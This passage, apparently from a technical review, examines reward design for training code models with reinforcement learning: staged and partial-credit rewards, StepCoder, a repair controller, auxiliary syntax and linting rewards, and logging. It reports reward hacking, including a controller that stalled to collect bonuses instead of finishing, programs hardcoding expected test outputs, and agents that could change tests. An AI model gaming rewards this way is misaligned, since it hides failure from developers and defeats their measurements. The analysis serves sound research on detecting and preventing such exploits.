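| Training | Valid syntax (%) | Passed at least one test (%) | Reported mean reward | Lowest mean the formula allows |
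|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 45 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| "PPO-simple" | 15 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| "PPO-fresh" | 25 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| "PPO-continue" | 60 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

PPO-continue started from the PPO-simple checkpoint and trained further with SecureCodeRL's staged reward. The pilot does not define PPO-simple's reward, but its discussion suggests that the reward was all-or-nothing. PPO-fresh seems to have started directly from the supervised model and used the staged reward.

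The most obvious problem is that PPO-continue had an extra phase of training. A third variant with the staged reward in both phases would separate the effect of reward order from the effect of more training, but the pilot didn't include one. The sample is also only 20 prompts, so the 5% is one prompt, and the gap in valid syntax between PPO-continue and the supervised model is three programs (12 against 9).

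The reported mean rewards do not match the pilot's reward formula. Every program earned the full 0.4 for security, and a program that parses earns at least another 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. With 45% valid syntax, the supervised model's mean must be at least 0.45, but the reported value is 0.40. PPO-continue should average at least 0.48, since one of its programs passed a test.

The reported values would fit if the functional score in the evaluation was the pass rate. The problems come from APPS+, a corrected version of APPS that Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *StepCoder*, with an average of three tests per problem. If one program in 20 passed one test in three, the mean would be 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/3)/20 = 0.41, and any variant that passed no tests would average 0.40. This is only a guess, but if it is right and training used the same score, the pilot never tested credit for parsing, running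 and printing.

The follow-up, *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), uses the same model on 100 prompts and explicitly describes a schedule that moves from an all-or-nothing reward to partial credit. With this schedule, 63% of the programs had valid syntax and 9% passed at least one test. With partial credit from the start, only 27% had valid syntax. PPO with the all-or-nothing reward did worse than supervised training alone.

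With 100 prompts, a gap between 63% and 27% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Longer training could still explain it, because the abstract gives no training budgets and the two variants may not have had the same number of updates. The abstract also doesn't report what share of programs passed every test, so it doesn't show that the schedule produced any correct programs. Passing at least one test is a weak measure of progress, because a program that always prints "yes" will often pass one on a yes-or-no problem.

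The incentives make it hard to justify using an all-or-nothing reward before partial credit. An all-or-nothing reward gives almost no information about a model that solves nothing, and in the pilot the first phase seems to have damaged the model, cutting valid syntax from 45% to 15%. Partial credit then did better from this weaker start than from the supervised model, possibly because PPO trains a critic alongside the policy. If the second phase kept the critic from the first, it would have started with better reward estimates than a new critic could give. In that case, training the critic alone for a period should bring the same benefit without harming the policy.

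### Changing the task or the tests

*StepCoder* keeps the reward fixed, using *CodeRL*'s four values throughout, and makes the task easier at first. Dou and colleagues give the model the problem together with most of a reference solution and ask it to write the rest. Once it completes the program correctly often enough, they remove more of the solution, until it has to write everything from the problem statement.

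The number of steps is the square root of the number of conditional statements in the reference solution, rounded up. A solution with nine conditionals has three steps, so the model first writes roughly the last third of the program, then the last two thirds, and finally all of it.

This approach raises the success rate instead of lowering the break-even rate. Under *CodeRL*'s reward values, the break-even rate against program C is 19% when failed attempts crash. A model that solves a whole problem 5% of the time is below that rate, but it might finish the last third of a solution in half its attempts. Correct programs also appear in more rollouts, so partial credit is less necessary.

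On APPS+, a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model solved 31.7% of the problems after ordinary PPO and 35.5% when training also used this task schedule. StepCoder's second component, which ignores tokens in lines that the tests never execute, gave 34.6% by itself, and the two components together gave 36.1%. The task schedule thus raised the score by 3.8 points by itself and by 1.5 points when added to the other component. On competition problems, the hardest group, it raised the score from 5.0% to 8.6%, but that group has only about 140 test problems, so the gain is roughly five problems.

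The method needs a reference solution for every training problem. A designer without these solutions can start with easier problems, but they have to teach a skill that the harder ones require. Sun and colleagues tried this on HAS as an alternative to the pass-rate phase. They trained the model on basic factories, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. After training on REGEX, which involves recognising patterns as HAS does, the model learned to solve almost every HAS problem. After training on the other family, which treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers, its success rate on HAS stayed low.

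*TAROT* (2026) schedules the tests. Wang, Li and Cheng describe a method that builds test suites in tiers and adapts the order of training to the model's ability. The two kinds of schedule are harder to separate here because the tests determine the reward. If an early stage scored programs only on small inputs, program D would count as correct and earn the full reward until training added large inputs. Until then, even an all-or-nothing reward would not favor E over D.

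## Training runs in which partial scores rose and correct programs did not

Most of the reward changes above did not reduce the number of correct programs that models wrote. In the runs below, a partial score rose, often by a lot, while the number of correct programs fell to zero, did not rise, or rose far less than the score. The models range from a few thousand parameters to seven billion, so some runs are better evidence than others about training a large code model.

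### A repair controller that stopped finishing

A student project at Stanford University in 2026 trained a small controller to direct the repair of buggy Python functions. The controller is a network of 6,729 parameters that reads 30 numbers, such as the count of failing tests and its own last three actions, and picks one of eight actions. Five of these prompt Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a code model whose weights stay fixed, to make a minimal edit, refactor, write a new test, criticise the code or revise it. The other three (inspecting the code, running the tests and ending the episode) do not call the model. An episode stops after 20 steps if the controller has not ended it.

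The students compared three rewards. The sparse one is 1 if the controller ends the episode while all visible tests pass, and 0 otherwise. The cost-aware one subtracts a charge at the end for the tokens and test runs used:

R = success − 0.1·(tokens / 2500) − 0.05·(test runs / 5)

The shaped reward adds eight terms to the sparse one, to encourage the controller to check its work:

| Event | Reward |
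|---|---|
| first test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| each test that stops failing | +0.05 |
| a new valid test | +0.05 |
| a new test that catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| ending without having tested | −0.05 |
| repeating an action | −0.02 |
| a syntax error | −0.05 |
| writing redundant tests | −0.02 |

Five controllers were trained with each reward for about 4,000 steps each, then evaluated on 29 problems from HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval. The "solved" column shows the average of the middle half of the five results.

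| Reward | Solved (%) | Steps per episode | Actions that run tests (%) | Actions that end the episode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 73.6 | 6.4 | 8 to 9 | 15 |
| Cost-aware | 78.2 | 5.2 | 8 | 19 |
| Shaped | 0.0 | 14.5 | 31 | 4 |

All five controllers with the shaped reward solved no problems at the end of training. Four of them had solved 80% to 90% of a ten-problem sample after about nine updates, but they had lost that ability by update 29.

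Ending an episode earns at most 1 and stops all other rewards. A valid new test that catches a bug earns 0.15, so a controller that alternated between writing such tests and running them could collect up to 1.5 in 20 steps. The students had already closed one loophole by limiting the bonus for running tests to the first run after each edit, but the controllers still collapsed. A controller could also earn credit by breaking a test and repairing it, because the list includes a reward for each test that stops failing but no matching penalty for a test that starts to fail. Potential-based shaping would include that penalty.

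A controller could have earned both rewards, so the incentives do not fully explain the zero. The highest total comes from collecting bonuses for 19 steps and ending the episode on the last step with all tests passing, but the controllers did not find this strategy. Ending at step five gave up 15 steps of bonuses, so training probably made ending less likely in general, including on the last step, where it would have given up nothing.

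The evaluation probably exaggerates how much the controllers changed. At 14.5 steps per episode, a 4% chance of ending at each step means about 0.58 endings per episode, so in training the controllers still ended more than half of their episodes themselves. The same calculation gives 0.99 for the cost-aware reward. In the final evaluation, the controller appears to have always taken its most probable action, and an action with a 4% chance is rarely the most probable.

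The incentive to delay is the same one that rewarded stalling in the earlier example with several drafts, and it does not depend on the size of the network. The size of the effect may differ with other controllers, since this one received only 30 numbers per step and could not learn to write better code. Even with the sparse reward, its choices were still nearly random after 4,000 steps, with entropy (a measure of randomness) at 94.7% of the maximum. A single call to the code model without a controller solved 79.3% of the problems, so none of the controllers was worth using. The students tested only one set of bonuses and did not remove them one at a time, so nobody knows which ones caused the harm.

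Granting the bonuses only in episodes that end with all tests passing would remove the reward for never finishing. It would still reward delay, because a controller could collect bonuses before finishing, so the total bonus would also need a limit well below 1.

### Rewards for parsing and for clean code

Whole code models have also been trained on scores that do not involve tests. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, did this with diffusion language models, which start from a row of blank tokens and fill them in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. They trained two such models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder 7B, with five rewards, one at a time:

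- Format: 1 if the response contains code that the training software can extract.
- Syntax: 1 if the code parses.
- Static checking: the score from Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code without running it, divided by 10. Pylint looks for problems such as undefined names, unreachable code and poor style.
- Similarity: a comparison with the reference solution's tokens and syntax tree.
- Tests: the result of running the program.

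The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training on a set of hard problems.

| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Static checking | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

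On LiveCodeBench, DiffuCoder solved about half as many problems when trained on syntax alone (7.3%) as when trained on tests (14.9%). This is not surprising, because a syntax reward gives a program that prints a fixed wrong answer the same score as a correct one. But DiffuCoder solved 14.0% when trained with a format reward, which has the even weaker requirement that a response contain some code. This may be because almost every response soon earned the format reward, which made most groups of responses uninformative and left the model close to its starting point. The comparison does not include the two models' scores before reinforcement learning, which would help to settle this.

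Dream-Coder showed the opposite pattern, solving about twice as many LiveCodeBench problems after training on syntax (7.7%) as after training on tests (3.6%). Static checking barely helped (4.0%). Every result comes from a single run. Since the two models' results conflict, the drop in DiffuCoder's score is a reason for caution about syntax rewards, not an estimate of their usual effect.

The evaluation rule also makes the differences look larger. Ouyang and colleagues drew three programs per problem and counted the problem as solved only if all three passed every test. If all HumanEval problems were equally hard, DiffuCoder's scores of 53.9% and 67.1% would correspond to success rates of 81% and 88% for a single program. Static checking's 13-point advantage over tests could therefore come partly from more consistent output.

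The definition of the test reward is also unclear. The introduction describes it as binary, with 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 otherwise, but the formula in the appendix is the pass rate. If the formula is right, the comparison is between two kinds of partial credit and doesn't include all-or-nothing reward.

The test reward seems to have done poorly mainly because too few programs passed any tests. In a separate experiment, Ouyang and colleagues filled in part of the reference solution during training, much as *StepCoder* does for autoregressive models. With the test reward, revealing a random quarter of the solution's tokens raised DiffuCoder's score from 14.9% to 16.3% on LiveCodeBench and from 53.9% to 68.1% on HumanEval. Both of the raised scores are higher than static checking achieved without hints. Static checking did best on LiveCodeBench, at 16.5%, when the hints revealed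 half of the solution in complete syntactic units.

The best reward also changed with the difficulty of the training problems. Static checking was the strongest single reward on the hard set, where few programs passed any tests. On the easy set, similarity gave the best HumanEval score of any single reward. A model trained with a combined reward on problems of medium difficulty scored 16.2% on LiveCodeBench.

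### Adding easy rewards to the test reward

Ouyang and colleagues also trained with sums that included the test reward. The table gives LiveCodeBench scores.

| Reward | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| Tests and format | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Tests, format and syntax | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Tests, format, syntax and similarity | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Tests, format, syntax and static checking | 10.8 | 3.9 |
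| All five | 9.9 | 11.1 |

Every added reward lowered DiffuCoder's score and raised Dream-Coder's, though one of Dream-Coder's gains was slight. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that extra rewards interfere when the test reward is already informative and help when it is close to zero. That is plausible but hard to reconcile with the second row. Tests alone gave DiffuCoder 14.9% and format alone gave it 14.0%, but together they gave 8.9%. Nearly all programs earn the format reward, so adding it should change little. Variation between runs may explain much of the gap.

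In the training curves, each added component raised the total reward, but most of the rise came from the format and syntax rewards, which quickly approached their maximum. The test reward stayed low and noisy throughout, so the total alone would have suggested that training was going well when it was not.

A component's share of the total reward is not the same as its influence on training, however. Consider a group of four programs with three rewards of equal weight:

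| Program | Parses | Style | Passes every test | Total | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 | +0.45 |

Parsing supplies 57% of the total reward in this group but has no effect on the advantages, because all four programs receive it. One measure of a component's influence is its covariance with the total reward, divided by the variance of the total. These fractions always add up to 1, and here they are 0 for parsing, 0.24 for style and 0.76 for the tests.

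If no program passed, the tests would not affect the advantages, and style would determine all of them. The easy reward components that matter most are therefore those that keep varying between programs, such as Pylint's score or similarity. Syntax and format matter early in training and have little effect later, although they still penalize the occasional program that fails to parse.

### Fewer crashes and few extra passes

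Rewarding programs for running without errors is closer to rewarding correctness, since a program that crashes on a test cannot pass it. Wang and colleagues combined this reward with the pass rate to test SA-MRPO, which lowers a reward's weight as the model masters it, against GDPO, which keeps the weights fixed.

The first measure is the average pass rate, the mean fraction of tests passed across all sampled programs. The second is the error rate, the share of programs that fail to compile or crash. Neither measures how many programs are correct. All figures in the table are percentages for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

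| Benchmark | Pass rate before training | Pass rate, GDPO | Pass rate, SA-MRPO | Error rate before training | Error rate, SA-MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 43.8 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 19.6 | 9.9 |
| CodeContests | 12.4 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 32.9 | 15.5 |
| Codeforces | 8.7 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 34.4 | 9.0 |
| TACO | 29.0 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 23.1 | 12.4 |

Both methods improved error rates and pass rates on every benchmark, but a larger drop in errors did not always come with a larger gain in passes. On Codeforces, SA-MRPO reduced the error rate by 25.4 points, the largest drop of the four, but raised the pass rate by only 4.2 points, the smallest gain. On APPS, the error rate fell by 9.7 points and the pass rate rose by 10.0.

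Dividing the pass rate by the share of programs without errors gives a rough estimate of the share of tests those programs passed. It is rough because it assumes that programs with errors pass no tests, which is not always true. On Codeforces, the average program without errors passed about 13% of its tests before training, 14% after SA-MRPO and 12% after GDPO, so training mostly turned programs that crashed into programs that ran and gave wrong answers. On APPS, the same figure rose from 54% to 60% with SA-MRPO, so training there improved more than the programs' ability to run.

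On Codeforces, SA-MRPO had a higher pass rate than GDPO but also slightly more errors (9.0% against 8.6%).

A small rise in errors is what the method should produce if the two rewards conflict. Let g_run and g_pass be the gradients of the two rewards, meaning the changes to the model's weights that would raise each of them fastest, and let w_run and w_pass be the current reward weights. For a small update, the running reward falls when

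w_pass·(g_run · g_pass) < −w_run·‖g_run‖²

The left side is negative when changes that help programs pass tests also make them crash more often, as a switch to more ambitious algorithms might. SA-MRPO lowers w_run once most programs run, which makes the condition easier to meet. Wang and colleagues accept this tradeoff and do not claim that the model will keep earning a reward after mastering it.

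These results cannot show whether rewarding programs for running helped, because no training run used the pass rate alone as its reward. They also do not show how many programs were fully correct.

In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) do report how often generated robot-control programs succeed completely, on a benchmark of 80 tasks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, using rewards from a grammar check, a linter (a static checker like Pylint) and a robot simulator. Where possible, they assigned each reward to the tokens responsible for it instead of to the whole program.

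| Outcome | Before training | After training | Untrained 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python error | 77 | 11 | 5 |
| Impossible in the simulator | 3 | 28 | 19 |
| Ran but did not do the task | 0 | 27 | 26 |
| Solved | 0 | 14 | 30 |

Python errors fell by 66 and solved tasks rose from zero to 14, so about one in five of the repaired programs did what the task asked. This is progress, but the paper's headline result, a 51% reduction in execution failures, counts all 41 programs that ran to the end, including 27 that did not do the task. Of the trained model's programs that ran, 34% were correct, compared with 54% for the untrained seven-billion-parameter model. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues did not train versions with individual rewards removed, so it is unclear which rewards produced the 14 solutions.

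Training with an easy reward can also leave a model less accurate than it was at the start. Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, trained a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With GRPO, the share of over-long answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 85.6% to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 55.4% to 50.2%. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of over-long answers.

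Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. It raised accuracy to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. More answers were too long than without this condition (29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO), but the GDPO model was now more accurate than before training and still far more concise. The same kind of condition protected correctness when Chambon and colleagues rewarded fast programs.

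### All-or-nothing reward and weak tests

Results like these have led some developers to drop or restrict partial credit. *COBALT*, for example, dropped the continuous pass rate. Verma saw reward rise for 1,302 steps in one run while accuracy fell, and recommends making additional rewards depend on correctness when a model starts to exploit them. An all-or-nothing reward goes further by giving incomplete programs no reward at all.

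That protection covers only incomplete programs that fail at least one test. If a wrong program passes every test, the all-or-nothing reward gives it the full 1, as the pass rate would, and the optimiser reinforces it as if it were correct.

If each problem asks for a yes-or-no answer and has three tests, with either answer equally likely on each test, a program that always prints "yes" passes all three tests on one problem in eight. It earns the full reward on those problems, so no real attempt can earn more. With 20 tests per problem, this would happen on about one problem in a million. More tests therefore make the all-or-nothing reward more reliable, although they leave less room for auxiliary terms when the reward is the pass rate.

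A program can also pass by hardcoding the outputs that particular tests expect instead of computing them. An agent that works on a whole project may be able to change the tests or how they run. Removing partial credit solves neither problem, because partial credit doesn't cause them. The designer has to deny the agent access to the tests and check the results with separate tests that don't affect the reward.

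A second experiment in the work on robot programs shows why such a check is useful. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues trained the same model on general Python problems, with a reward that combined unit tests, syntax, linting and similarity of data flow. The model's score rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, and from 41.3% to 55.6% on MBPP+, which has many more tests per problem. If the two scores cover the same problems, about 10% of the programs that passed the MBPP tests before training failed the MBPP+ tests, compared with about 15% after training.

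Roughly a quarter of the apparent 19.3-point gain disappeared with better tests, so the score on the original tests overstates the improvement. The model may have learned to exploit weak tests, or the problems it newly solved may be harder ones with more edge cases to miss.

Errors in the other reward components can also hurt training. In a mathematics experiment with a three-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues set about 30% of the length rewards to zero, regardless of answer length. This lowered accuracy by 5.9 points for GDPO and 10.2 points for another method, DVAO, although the correctness reward was unchanged. Training without the errors had raised accuracy by only 9.9 to 11.7 points, so DVAO lost almost all of its gain. SA-MRPO lost between 2.1 and 2.7 points. These are single runs, but a linter or timing measurement that often misjudges programs could plausibly have a similar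 effect in code training.

### What to log during a run

The total reward would have hidden most of these failures, so a training log should record each component separately, before weighting. It should include each component's average and its share of the variance within groups, calculated as in the four-program example. The average shows which score is rising, and the variance share shows which one most affects the updates. When the average for running without errors is 0.95 and the tests account for almost none of the variance, the policy is no longer learning to solve problems. Verma's handbook likewise lists the reward components as the first thing to check when reward rises and evaluation scores fall.

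The second quantity is the share of programs that pass every test on held-out problems, using tests that are never part of the reward. It is also worth running extra tests on the training problems to see how many of the rewarded programs are wrong. If 20% of programs pass the training tests and 15% also pass the extra ones, a quarter of the full rewards go to wrong programs. The evaluation set must be large enough to detect a decline. Verma found that the ranking in a comparison based on 36 samples changed when he extended it to 500. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 8 points with 36 independent samples and about 2 points with 500.

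The third is how often an incomplete program scores higher than a correct one in the same group. For every group that contains both kinds, the training code can pair each correct program with each incomplete one and calculate

inversion rate = (pairs in which the incomplete program earns more) / (all such pairs)

If a program counts as correct when it passes the training tests, a reward without auxiliary terms always has an inversion rate of zero, so a nonzero rate means that an auxiliary term is too large. Repeating the calculation with the extra tests also reveals wrong programs that earn more than correct ones because the training tests are too weak. The calculation excludes groups without a correct program, so the log should include the number of groups counted.

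The brute-force problem can occur even when the inversion rate is zero, because an incomplete program can have a positive advantage while the correct one ranks first. Counting incomplete programs with a positive advantage, separately for groups with and without a correct program, detects this case. For multi-step agents, also tracking average episode length and the share of episodes the agent ends itself would have exposed the repair controller's problem within its first 20 or 30 updates.
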